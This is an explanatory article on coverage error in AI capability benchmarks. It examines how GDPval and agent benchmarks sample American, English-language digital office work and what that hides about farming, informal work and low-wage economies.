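# Whose economy AI capability evaluations sample, and what that hides

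## How a set of test tasks stands for an economy

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Most are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule for scoring the answer. Testers run the same benchmark on different models to compare them. Early benchmarks for language models were largely exam-style questions. Many newer ones test agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as files, email or a browser. For example, a tester might give an agent a folder of invoices and a blank spreadsheet, then score the finished accounts.

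Developers, economists and governments use results on a few hundred tasks as evidence about how much office work AI can take over, how fast productivity will grow, or whether a model is safe to release. Most of the tasks are in English and come from American occupations, and professionals in rich countries write and grade them. Generalizing from these tasks to the whole economy is an inference from a sample, and survey statisticians have spent decades working out when such inferences go wrong.

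The usual starting point for tasks about work is O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free US Department of Labor database. It describes roughly 900 occupations in detail and lists short task statements for each, about 19,000 in all. The department's contractors collect most of the task ratings by sampling American businesses and then workers inside them, and they turn to occupational experts where workers are hard to find. Test designers like O\*NET because it covers nearly all of a very large economy and its codes match official American statistics on employment and wages, which lets them attach a headcount or a dollar value to each occupation. OpenAI used it in choosing occupations for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and economists use it to compute exposure scores, which estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up.

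### Populations, frames and an online poll

The target population of a claim is the full set of tasks, workers or users that the claim is about. The sampling frame is the list from which the test items come. Coverage error is the difference between the result on the frame and the result on the target population, caused by what the frame omits. *Total Survey Error framework*, a chapter from an online statistics course, points out that a complete census of the frame would have the same coverage error as a small sample from it. Adding ten thousand test items from the same list would therefore make a score more precise without reducing its coverage error.

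Pew Research Center's *Coverage Error in Internet Surveys* (2015) gives an example from opinion polling. Pew, an American polling organisation, ran a panel meant to represent all US adults living in households. Most members answered online, but about 18% could not or would not, so Pew generally interviewed them by post. Pew then recalculated 406 results without the postal group to see what an online-only poll would have reported.

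Polling only online changed more than two-thirds of Pew's results by a percentage point or less, and barely changed its measures of political preference. Nine results moved by five points or more, all about the internet or digital technology. For example, the online-only poll put daily internet use at 82% of adults, compared with 69% in the full sample.

Pew had already weighted both sets of figures, the standard remedy. Weighting counts some answers more than others so that the sample matches the known make-up of the population. If a group is 20% of the population but 10% of the sample, each of its answers counts double. Pew weighted the online group to the same targets as the full sample, including age, education, race and region, and the 13-point gap remained. Among people aged 65 and over, the gap was far wider, 74% against 39%. The weighting used older people who are online to represent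 older people who stay offline, and the two groups differ greatly on this question.

The online sample also distorted comparisons between groups. Black adults in it were more likely to have jobs than white adults (65% against 61%), but in the full sample they were less likely to (54% against 62%).

The nine large coverage errors all occurred where the reason for leaving people out was closely tied to what Pew was measuring. A task tends to enter an AI benchmark because somebody can write it down, hand it over as files and grade the result on a screen, and those same properties make it easier for a language model. Benchmark scores are therefore likely to have large coverage errors, as Pew's question on internet use did, rather than the smaller errors of its questions on politics.

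### The coverage formula

The size of the error follows from simple arithmetic. The true result for the whole population is an average of two parts, the part the frame covers and the part it leaves out, each weighted by its share. Subtract that average from the result on the covered part and what remains is:

error = share left out × (result on the covered part − result on the part left out)

In an invented example, a frame covers 20% of the work in an economy. A model passes 60% of the covered tasks and would pass 30% of the rest. The true rate is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30, or 36%. The tester reports 60%, so the error is 24 points, which matches the formula, 0.8 × (60 − 30). Changing one number at a time shows how the uncovered share and the gap in pass rates combine to produce the error.

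| Share of work covered (invented) | Pass rate, covered tasks | Pass rate, the rest | True rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 30% | 36% | +24 points |
| 80% | 60% | 30% | 54% | +6 points |
| 20% | 60% | 55% | 56% | +4 points |
| 20% | 60% | 70% | 68% | −8 points |

A narrow frame does little harm if the model performs about equally well outside it, as in the third row. If the model does better outside, the benchmark understates its overall performance. A case against a test therefore needs evidence both that the test leaves out most of the world's work and that results differ in the part left out. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology (1990), a group of US government statisticians, likewise warned that undercoverage causes serious bias if the missed people are very different from those the survey reaches. As an example of undercoverage, the committee estimated that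 the Current Population Survey, the source of the official US unemployment rate, missed 23% of Hispanic males aged 14 and over.

The formula can also be used to calculate the difference between the groups from the error and the missing group's share. In Pew's poll, the postal group was about 18% of adults and the error on daily internet use was 13 points, so the difference must have been about 13 ÷ 0.18, or 72 points. That puts daily use in the postal group near 10%, though this is rough because Pew weighted the two samples separately. Pew could check such a figure because it had posted questionnaires.

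Most AI testers have no postal group. In the invented example, such a tester would know only that the frame covers 20% of the work and that the model passes 60% of that share. The true pass rate for all the work could be anywhere from 12%, if the model would fail everything outside the frame, to 92%, if it would pass everything there. Narrowing that range requires an assumption from outside the test.

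### Why reweighting cannot fill an empty group

One way to make a test represent a different economy is to reweight its existing items. If bookkeeping is a larger share of jobs in Kenya than in the United States, for example, the bookkeeping tasks would count for more. This works as long as bookkeeping in the test resembles bookkeeping in Kenya and the test has at least some items from every large group of Kenyan tasks, since reweighting can't make up for a group with no items.

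A group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the test, so computing the weight of an absent group means dividing by zero. Reweighting the groups that are present can't correct the result either. Suppose the 60% in the example comes from two equal halves, legal tasks with a pass rate of 70% and bookkeeping tasks with 50%. Any weighted average of the two falls between 50% and 70%, so no choice of weights can produce the true rate of 36%.

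Weighting can even make an estimate worse, because it makes the sample resemble the frame (the list it was drawn from), which may itself be wrong. *Total Survey Error framework* gives the fictitious example of a firm whose staff list lacks two new employees and still includes two who have left. Average earnings are 1,515 on the list and 1,475 among the real staff. One sample from the list happens to contain too many women and gives 1,506. Weighting the sexes back to equal shares moves the estimate to 1,512, which is closer to the list's average but further from the real one.

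The two departed employees are an example of overcoverage, the opposite fault, in which the frame includes things outside the target population. An AI test of American health-insurance billing has the same fault when someone uses its score to judge how well AI can do the work of Tanzania's economy.

Statisticians have two real remedies when a sample leaves out part of the population. The first is to collect data from the missing group. *The Undercoverage–Nonresponse Tradeoff* describes the ideal as giving every member of the target population a known chance of selection above zero. For online panels in the United States, NORC, a survey research organisation, recommends giving people without the internet an offline way to take part. For a benchmark, the equivalent is to write new tasks from the missing kinds of work. The second remedy takes almost no effort. It is to define the target population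 to equal the frame, the list from which the sample is drawn, and so claim only what that list can support. The Federal Committee includes this among its strategies for limiting coverage error. For example, the claim "This model passes 60% of these American office tasks" has no coverage error because it is only about the tasks on the list.

### How the world's work is distributed

The more the rest of the world's work differs from American work, the more an American frame might leave out. The contrast is sharpest in farming. The United Nations' *Employment by economic activity* (2025) reports that agriculture provided 26.1% of jobs worldwide in 2023, but 1.6% in the United States. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, puts the world total at 916 million people. IICA's *Employment in the agri-food sector* (2024) quotes World Bank authors who give 64% of employment in low-income countries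 and 11% in high-income countries, but their figures cover the whole agrifood sector, which is broader than farming.

Informal work, meaning work outside formal contracts, registration or social protection, is even more common. It made up 57.9% of world employment in 2025, slightly more than the 57.4% of 2015, and 88.6% of employment in the least developed countries, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*. eTrade for all reports that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that produces the estimates, expects 2.1 billion people to hold informal jobs in 2026.

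| Region | Agriculture, share of jobs, 2023 | Informal work, share of jobs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 26.1% | 57.9% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 49.0% | 87.6% |
| Southern Asia | 41.0% | 85.6% |
| Northern Africa | 21.5% | 62.7% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 13.1% | 51.2% |
| United States | 1.6% | 8.1% (Northern America and Europe together) |

These numbers also have weaknesses. Where countries run few labour surveys, the ILO fills the gaps with modelled estimates, and Our World in Data, which republishes the farming series, passes on a warning against using those estimates to compare countries. Small differences between neighbours may mean nothing, but a gap between 1.6% and 49% is too large to dismiss for this reason.

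The task statements for farm occupations in O\*NET describe American farms, with tractors, hired crews and equipment to maintain. The database has no entry for someone who grows maize on a hectare with a hoe, stores it at home and sells the surplus by the road. It also has none for someone who repairs phones at a market stall, lends to neighbours and minds a cousin's shop, because it is organised by occupation and this person's work spans several.

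The share of the world's work that an American task list leaves out depends on how much its tasks overlap with those done elsewhere, so worker counts alone can't show it. The United States employs roughly 160 million people, under 5% of the about 3.5 billion workers worldwide that FAO's figures imply. But an accountant in Lagos does much of what an accountant in Ohio does, so an American task list covers a good part of both jobs. Nobody has measured this overlap well for the world as a whole.

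There is also direct evidence that gains from AI can cross borders. A commentary from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, cites research in which the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond examined customer service at a large American software company. Of the 5,179 workers they covered, 83% were outside the United States. An AI assistant raised the rate at which they resolved customers' problems by 14% on average, and by 34% among novices and low-skilled staff. Those workers held formal, screen-based jobs with an American firm, so the result suggests that gains can transfer between countries within one kind of job, but it has little bearing on the maize grower.

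### Five ways a test can be narrow

A test can be American, or rich-country, in several respects at once, and fixing one leaves the others as they were.

The most visible choice is which tasks to include. A designer who starts from American occupations and keeps only work that fits in a computer file excludes a great deal of work before writing any test items.

Many multilingual benchmarks are translated tests, whose items were first written in another language, usually English. A question about American tax forms still tests knowledge of American tax forms when it is translated into Swahili. A native test is written from the start in the language and setting it is meant to measure, so its content changes along with its words, but it costs more and its scores are harder to compare between languages. The difficulty is greatest for low-resource languages, which have little digital text for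 training or testing models.

The people who write and grade the tasks decide what a good answer looks like. If the graders of a business letter prefer directness, a reply that would suit a client in Osaka loses points, even when the task and the language are both right. Using a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output, does not remove the problem, because the judge's standards also depend on what it was trained on.

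The human baseline is the human performance with which testers compare the model. In most work benchmarks it comes from experienced professionals, which is sensible where the alternative to AI is an experienced professional. But for a trader who has never been able to afford an accountant, a model that does worse than the expert may still be much better than what she has, so a narrow test understates how useful the model is to her.

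Prices determine how much money a model's performance saves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model does a two-hour task for $10 in computing charges. Where workers earn $40 an hour, using the model saves $70. Where they earn $3 an hour, a worker can do the task for $6, so using the model loses $4 even though it performs equally well. Prices also act as hidden weights when a test designer picks occupations by their total wage bill. One worker earning $100,000 then counts as much as fifty earning $2,000 each, and people who grow their own food get no weight for that work.

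The coverage formula applies directly to tasks and languages, since in both cases some part of the population has no test items. Graders, baselines and prices instead change the result on the covered tasks, or what that result means, and adding more tasks will not correct for them. Much of this fits what the Federal Committee calls relevance error, the difference between what a study ideally set out to measure and what its specifications actually measure.

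### The early-warning defence

The main practical excuses for narrow sampling are that expert graders are expensive and that comparing models requires everyone to use the same items. The principled defence is that some tests exist to give early warning, and these should sample the tasks where capability appears first, just as a river authority puts its flood gauges upstream. Such a test doesn't need to represent the whole economy, because it isn't meant to estimate average capability across it.

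For language models, "upstream" plausibly means English, software and professional work on a computer. Training text is most plentiful there, developers can check answers quickly, and customers pay the most. A tester who spread the same budget evenly across the world's workers would put about a quarter of it into farming. That tester would probably notice a jump in programming ability later than one who tested only programming.

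Such a test supports some claims well. One success shows that a model can do a certain kind of task under the test's conditions, whatever the other tasks in the population are. Repeating the same items every year shows whether capability on them is rising and how fast, and running them on several models shows which is ahead on that kind of work.

A set of test tasks cannot show what percentage of jobs, or of the world's work, AI can do, or when the economic effects will arrive. The Center for Global Development's commentary argues that technical capability reaches the labour market only through firms, regulators, consumers and institutions, all of which move slowly. *Next-Billion AI Index* (Rawat, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's capability benchmarks implicitly assume mature infrastructure and enterprise capacity, and that in much of Africa and India cost, connectivity and local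 fit therefore matter more to adoption than the top score. The paper proposes a different kind of index, tried out in interviews with eleven practitioners, but does not measure how far benchmark results fall in those settings.

The defence also assumes that a model weak on tasks in the sampling frame will be at least as weak elsewhere. If that holds, a low score is reassuring about work well beyond the test. But if models sometimes acquire an ability first in work that nobody samples, a low score doesn't show that they lack it.

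Testing in English, where models are strongest, is a cautious way to look for dangerous abilities because it shows the worst case early. But developers have probably also trained refusals most thoroughly in English, so an English test of whether a model refuses harmful requests shows the best case. The safety margin (the distance between the measured level of risk and the level judged unacceptable) then looks wider than it is for people who use the model in other languages.

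## GDPval: tasks chosen from the American economy

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to test whether AI models can produce the documents that professionals hand to a client or manager, such as a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. The name refers to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe in *GDPval* how they chose the occupations, with enough detail for others to repeat the selection using the same government tables or another country's.

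### From nine sectors to 44 occupations

GDPval's task selection starts with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Together they make up 75.7% of GDP. The threshold excludes agriculture, at about 1%, as well as construction, transport, and hotels and restaurants.

The team then assigned each occupation to the single sector that employs the most people in that occupation. This rule oddly puts private detectives under retail trade, along with all general managers, even though general managers work in every kind of firm.

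The team next tested whether each occupation's work was "predominantly digital". GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, labelled each of the occupation's O\*NET task statements 1 for digital or knowledge work, or 0 for manual or physical work. The team then averaged the labels, giving more weight to tasks with higher O\*NET ratings for frequency, importance and relevance, and kept the occupations that scored at least 60%.

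Finally, the team ranked each sector's remaining occupations by total pay (roughly the number of employees times their average pay) and took the top five. Retail trade supplied only four, presumably because too few of its occupations passed the digital test, so the total is 44 rather than 45.

| Sector | Share of US GDP | Chosen occupation with the most total pay | Chosen occupation with the least |
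|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 13.8% | Property managers, $24.5bn | Concierges, $1.8bn |
| Government | 11.3% | Compliance officers, $33.8bn | Recreation workers, $11.5bn |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | Production supervisors, $51.1bn | Mechanical engineers, $31.6bn |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 8.1% | Software developers, $239.2bn | Project managers, $108.8bn |
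| Health care and social assistance | 7.6% | Registered nurses, $323.1bn | Medical secretaries, $37.9bn |
| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | Financial managers, $147.7bn | Financial analysts, $39.7bn |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | General managers, $477.2bn | Private detectives, $2.4bn |
| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | Non-technical sales representatives, $103.2bn | Order clerks, $3.9bn |
| Information | 5.4% | Producers and directors, $16.6bn | Film and video editors, $2.4bn |

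Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, a little over a quarter of the roughly $10.5 trillion that all American employees earn. The benchmark therefore covers much less of the economy than the sectors' 75.7% share of GDP might suggest.

A sector's share of GDP is a poor guide to how much work people do in it, even inside the United States. Real estate comes first in the table largely because national accounts include the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes. No one is employed to produce that rent, but it helps explain why the benchmark has tasks for concierges and none for electricians.

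GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. OpenAI published five from each occupation, 220 in all, and calculated its headline scores on those. Every occupation therefore counts equally. Concierges affect the score as much as general managers, whose combined earnings are 265 times as large. A score of 50% doesn't mean that a model can match experts on half of American office work, whether measured in hours or in dollars.

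### A loose test for occupations and a strict one for tasks

The digital test is looser than its name suggests. Patwardhan and colleagues show the full calculation for counter and rental clerks, the people who hire out cars, tools or formal wear. GPT-4o labelled ten of the occupation's sixteen tasks as digital, including explaining rental fees and advising customers on how to look after the goods. It labelled greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as manual. The occupation scored 63.9%, and relabelling any one of the ten digital tasks as manual would have dropped it below 60% and out of the benchmark.

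Registered nurses scored 81% and supervisors of police 76%, because much of what O\*NET lists for them is assessing, recording, planning and talking. OpenAI's models then screened each submitted task and flagged any that weren't done mainly on a computer or had missing files. GDPval's nursing tasks involve writing notes and care plans, but not turning a patient or noticing that one has gone pale.

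The team wanted its tasks to cover most of the general work activities that O\*NET lists, such as analysing data or communicating with supervisors. The 220 public tasks cover 26 of the 41 activities (63%), which the paper's abstract describes as "the majority", but only 208 of the 1,470 specific task statements (14%).

### The people who set the standard

The team recruited professionals through LinkedIn and direct outreach and accepted about one applicant in ten. Each had at least four years' experience in the occupation, and the average was 14. They also needed a record of promotion and recognition, and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. The lowest pay was $40 an hour. All wrote and graded in English, and most lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. The team recorded only their region and work history.

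The paper names about sixty of the experts' past employers, including Goldman Sachs, Boeing, Kmart, Massachusetts General Hospital and the US Air Force. A few are foreign, such as BBC News, Samsung and SAP, but none has its headquarters in a low- or middle-income country. The short profiles of individual experts give the same impression. One is a lawyer who had been a partner at large firms in New York and California, and another is a retail executive who had run more than $1 billion of business in beauty brands. A sales manager had worked for companies based in the United States, China and Sweden, but always selling to American retailers.

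These experts supplied both the tasks and the human answers used for comparison. Other professionals from the same occupation graded the work. Each grader saw the task and two unlabelled answers, one by a model and one by the expert, and chose the better or declared a tie. For each of the 220 tasks, the team took three answers from every model and gave each answer to three graders, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average. If each one needed a separate hour at the minimum rate of $40, grading would cost at least $79,000 for each of the seven models tested.

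That expense is a large part of why GDPval is narrow. The grading reflects taste as well as correctness, because experts could consider style, layout and relevance. Two graders agreed about 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues did not test whether accountants in Mumbai or nurses in Nairobi would pick the same winners, so the size of any national preference in the scores is unknown.

### Scores since 2025

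Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, led the first results. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 was 38.8%, Jack Clark reported in the newsletter *Import AI 429*. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released fifteen months before GPT-5, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. In updated results from 2026, several newer models passed 50% and the best reached roughly 74%.

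Models did best on GDPval tasks that take a person less than two hours, and worse as tasks grew longer. Real requests at work rarely come with full instructions, so in one experiment the team cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints about where to find the data or how to lay out the result. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. By the coverage formula, a benchmark of fully specified tasks will therefore overstate how well GPT-5 does on office work in general, including in America.

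*GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, is the most recent large comparison. The company gives each model a command line and a web browser to work on the GDPval tasks as an agent, then compares pairs of finished answers and turns the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 1,856. Each rating has a margin of about 25 points either way, so the three are effectively tied.

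These ratings show how models compare with one another. The scale sets one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600, and under the usual Elo formula the leader would beat it in about 82% of contests. The ratings can't be read as percentages of human quality or used to extend the 2025 series, which ran from 13.7% to 47.6%.

According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the second version of the test also replaced a single model judge with a rotating panel of three, raised the limit on an agent's turns from 100 to 250 and updated the software available to it. Such details can affect the ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used 24 turns per task compared with the older model's 45.

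None of these revisions altered the frame, and version 2.1 still has the same 44 occupations in the same nine industries. OpenAI's own changes were to the description. The 2025 abstract referred to "real-world economically valuable tasks". *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026), the version presented at a machine learning conference, refers instead to "knowledge-work tasks" and adds the details about English and the experts' countries. The new description matches the frame more closely, though adding the word "American" would have brought it closer still.

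### The same rule applied to India

If OpenAI had applied its rule to Indian data, agriculture would easily pass the 5% test, since it produces close to a fifth of India's output in the national accounts. Construction would pass too. The first step would therefore produce a list of sectors that begins to reflect India's economy.

The digital test would then remove most of the occupations that agriculture has just added. Ploughing, transplanting rice, weeding, harvesting and feeding animals would all score 0, so farm labourers and the great majority of small farmers would fall well under 60%. A few occupations might pass, such as tea estate managers. Accountants and clerks who work for farm businesses wouldn't fill the remaining places, because the rule assigns each occupation to the sector where most of its members work, and for accountants that isn't farming. Agriculture would probably end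 up like American retail trade, with fewer than five occupations, some of them marginal.

The same filter distorts results far more for India than for the United States. Farming provides 1.6% of American jobs and about 46% of Indian ones. If a model scored 30 points lower on farm tasks than on everything else, and each job counted equally, a benchmark that perfectly covered everything except farming would overstate the model's result by half a point in the United States and by about 14 points in India.

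Small traders might do better on the test of whether work is digital. If explaining fees at a rental counter counts as digital, so should much of what an Indian shopkeeper does. But the next step ranks occupations by total pay, which has its own gap.

OpenAI took its pay figures from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, a survey by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The survey collects data from employers about their employees, and leaves out the self-employed, the owners of unincorporated firms, people who work in private households and unpaid family workers. It also omits most farms, covering only logging and some support services in the agricultural sector. These omissions are modest for the United States, but they affect some of GDPval's occupations. For example, many American estate agents work for themselves, so the $13.5 billion of total pay listed for them in the table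 behind the benchmark is an underestimate.

Such a survey would omit most workers in India. In the government's labour force survey for 2023–24, more than half of workers were self-employed, including unpaid helpers in family businesses, and only about a fifth had regular salaried jobs. Shopkeepers with no wage add nothing to an occupation's total pay, however many there are. The American method for hourly jobs would also be inaccurate for casual labourers, because it assumes 2,080 hours of work a year, or 40 hours every week, and farm labourers in India often find work only in certain seasons.

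An Indian GDPval built by the same rule would mostly cover salaried office work, such as that of software developers, bank managers, accountants and civil servants. It would be a useful benchmark, with tasks about Indian taxes and Indian clients, but it would still leave out the work of most of the Indian workforce.

Changing GDPval's occupation filter would help more than changing the country it samples. The 60% threshold applies to whole occupations, so it excludes the digital tasks in an occupation that is only 30% digital. A farmer with two hectares has to choose a seed variety, read the label on a pesticide, compare prices at two markets and fill in a form for a crop loan. A language model could attempt all of these tasks. Sampling individual tasks, and ranking occupations by the number of people in them, would bring such work into a test while still leaving out physical work such as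 ploughing.

### What a model saves at different wages

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announced GDPval, reported that frontier models were roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. The company added that these figures count only the model's running time and fees, not the human work of checking and correcting its output. The GDPval paper has a formula that includes some of this work.

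It describes a professional who asks a model to do a task, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. There are four quantities:

- H is the cost of a professional doing the task, $361 on average.
- R is the cost of a professional reviewing the model's attempt, $86 on average.
- M is the fee for running the model.
- w is the share of attempts that are good enough to use, which the team takes from the benchmark as 39% for GPT-5.

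The professional always pays M and R, and pays H as well in the remaining 1 − w of cases. The saving is the old cost divided by the new one:

saving ratio = H / (M + R + (1 − w)H)

A ratio above 1 means that the model saves money. The paper gives GPT-5's "naive" ratio, H divided by M, as 474, which implies that M was about $0.76. Putting in the numbers gives 361 / (0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361), or 361 / 307, which is 1.18. GPT-5 therefore saves about 15% of the original cost once somebody has checked its work and redone the failures.

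All the human costs in this calculation use American wages. Suppose wages are a twentieth as high, so that H is $18.05 and R is $4.30, while the model costs the same. The ratio hardly changes, to 1.12, because the cost of reviewing and redoing the work falls along with the wage. The naive ratio, however, drops from 474 to about 24.

The result depends much more on the fee. A GPT-5 answer cost 76 cents in 2025. Agents that work through dozens of steps can cost more per task, and Artificial Analysis counted 60 turns per task for two of Anthropic's models in September 2026. The right-hand column below uses an invented fee of $10.

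| Wage level and method | Model run costs $0.76 | Model run costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| US wages, naive ratio | 474 | 36 |
| One-twentieth of US wages, naive ratio | 24 | 1.8 |
| US wages, with review and rework | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| One-twentieth of US wages, with review and rework | 1.12 | 0.71 |

The higher fee makes little difference at American wages, but at the low wage it turns a saving into a loss, and the firm would spend about 40% more with the model than without it. Rearranging the formula shows that the model saves money only if M is less than wH − R, which is about $55 in the United States and $2.74 at the low wage.

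Better models raise w, which raises the limit. With the more recent top score of 74% instead of 39%, and the same $10 fee, the ratio is 1.90 at American wages and 0.95, still a small loss, at the low wage. A model can therefore improve enough to nearly halve the cost of a task in the United States and still be too expensive for the same task where wages are low. If the fee falls back to $0.76, both places gain about equally, with ratios of 2.00 and 1.85.

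The example assumes that the win rate and review time are the same in both places, but either could differ. GPT-5's 39% win rate comes from tasks that English-speaking professionals wrote, mostly in three rich countries. At the low wage and the $0.76 fee, the saving disappears if the win rate falls below 28%, which could happen if a model performs worse on Indian tax law than on American tax law. Review would also take longer where an experienced reviewer is hard to find.

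The formula has some problems wherever it is used. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that it undervalues the model, because a professional can often repair a weak draft or improve the prompt instead of starting again. It also ignores the harm a bad answer can do. When other experts reviewed the cases that GPT-5 had lost, they called about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. It is also unclear whether w includes ties. The paper defines w as the share of answers that graders rated better than the expert's, but the 39% is almost identical to the 38.8% that Clark gives for wins and ties together. If w does include ties, counting only wins would reduce the savings.

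### Limitations and headlines

In its limitations section, the GDPval paper calls its 44 occupations a limited first cut. It says the tasks exclude manual work and anything that requires unwritten know-how, private data, special software or conversation with other people. It adds that the tasks come with full instructions and allow only one attempt, and that expert grading is costly. Elsewhere, the team warns against using the results to make premature claims about job replacement.

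The GDPval paper does not list country or language among its limitations, though its abstract says that the sectors come from US GDP, and the 2026 version gives the experts' locations in an appendix. OpenAI's plans for expansion mention more occupations, industries and types of task, but not other countries or languages.

Outside descriptions of GDPval varied in how much of this they kept. Epoch AI, a research group, states that the sectors were the largest in US GDP and that the occupations are digital. Axios' headline, *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), limits the claim to office work. BusinessGhana gave its West African readers a headline about "a wide range of jobs", though the article noted that the test was based on the American economy.

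Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went furthest. He headlined his newsletter "Eval the world economy" ("eval" is short for evaluation) and wrote that the benchmark might become for the broad economy what SWE-Bench, a test of fixing software bugs, is for coding. He repeated the claim that models were 100 times faster and cheaper but left out OpenAI's caveat about oversight. Although his headline referred to the world economy, the full list of 44 occupations he printed included five in American real estate and none in farming.

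The correction doesn't undermine Clark's larger argument that AI companies now measure their systems against a broad variety of jobs and that the systems are already good at them. A model that matches experienced American professionals on so many kinds of document has a general ability, which probably extends to similar work in other countries. GDPval therefore gives good reason to expect effects on salaried office work in many countries. But it contains no evidence on how large those effects would be, and almost none on the work that most people in poorer countries do.

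### Reasons to start with the United States

OpenAI had sound reasons for starting with the American economy. Few other countries have statistics that connect tasks to wages as closely as O\*NET and the American wage survey do. High wages also make the United States the first place where an expensive model is worth using, as the $10 example shows, so a test meant to give early warning should sample tasks there.

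Evidence from early adoption supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that American firms and consumers are taking up AI quickly, but that most firms use it little or not at all and the effects on jobs and productivity so far appear small. By then, GDPval scores had risen several-fold in two years, much faster than the economic effects even in the country the benchmark samples.

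OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compares GDPval gains with how quickly departments in client businesses increased their use of its most capable models as new versions came out. Departments whose kind of work saw larger GDPval gains from GPT-5.6 tended to increase their use faster. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments. That accounts for about 12% of the variation and, with so few departments, could easily arise by chance. The result is weak support for using GDPval to forecast demand, and it comes entirely from businesses that already pay for ChatGPT.

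Some analysts think GDPval is too broad. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, call it a mistake to sample by share of GDP or by O\*NET occupation. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models pay for themselves, so they test eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model they tested scores 12%. The gap between that and 74% on GDPval comes partly from harder tasks and different scoring, but it shows how much a measure of AI's ability to do valuable work depends on whose work the tester chose. Their reasoning is hard to fault for tracking the frontier, but it offers nothing to a labour ministry in Delhi or Abuja.

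The most useful extension of GDPval for such a ministry might be a small one. OpenAI could keep some of the existing occupations, ask accountants, nurses and shop managers in Lagos or Mumbai to write tasks from their own files, and have local professionals grade the answers. This would still leave out farmers and street traders, but it would replace the low-wage calculation's assumption of an equal win rate with a measurement.

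## Agent benchmarks compared with American employment

GDPval leaves out most of the world's work, yet it covers more kinds of American work than almost any other test of AI agents. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with the whole US labour market. They found that the benchmarks concentrate on programming and largely miss other work Americans do on computers.

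### How a model matched tests to jobs

The 43 benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, but three of them (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) supply about two-thirds. Tasks within a large benchmark are often nearly identical, such as buying different products from an imitation web shop. Wang and colleagues therefore drew small batches from each benchmark until further batches added almost no new kinds of work. That left 10,288 tasks, usually no more than 300 per benchmark.

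OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared each task with an outline of American work based on O\*NET, which has 1,016 occupation titles, some without detailed data. The model listed every match among 23 job families, such as management or law, and 41 general activities, such as getting information. About 77% of tasks matched more than one job family. The team attached government figures for employment and pay to each occupation, and a second model labelled O\*NET's task statements as digital or physical.

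GPT-5 found a valid job family for 91.2% of the tasks and a valid activity for 95.5%. Two people reviewed 90 random examples and agreed with the model about 90% of the time. In a different check, described in the paper's appendix, three graduate students graded 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with 92% of the job families and 93% of the activities. The students were judging labels the model had already proposed, which tends to raise agreement. Some disagreements had no clear answer. For example, "build a music recommendation system" could belong under media or computing.

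Errors at this rate could easily double a very small share, but they couldn't explain the large share of benchmark tasks in the computing and mathematics family, which is the main result. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as finding that 39.7% of benchmarking effort is in mathematics and coding. Wang and colleagues put the family's share of US employment at 7.6%, while Wan and colleagues put it at 3.5%. The US wage survey supports the lower figure, counting a little over five million people in these occupations among roughly 155 million employees. With either figure, at least 32 of every 100 benchmark tasks would have to move to other job families for the benchmarks to match employment.

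Benchmarks include few examples from three other job families, even though most of the work in these families is digital. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and 88% of its work is digital. Architecture and engineering accounts for 0.7% of the examples and is 71% digital. Law accounts for 0.3%, or fewer than 60 examples, and is 70% digital. The shares of examples are based on a total of 19,179, which is larger than the sample, probably because a task that matches two families counts twice.

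Benchmarks cover work activities just as unevenly. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by how much the activity matters in it. They hardly test dealing with other people, which is part of nearly every job. Most tasks outside computing, business and office work also have no more than six steps.

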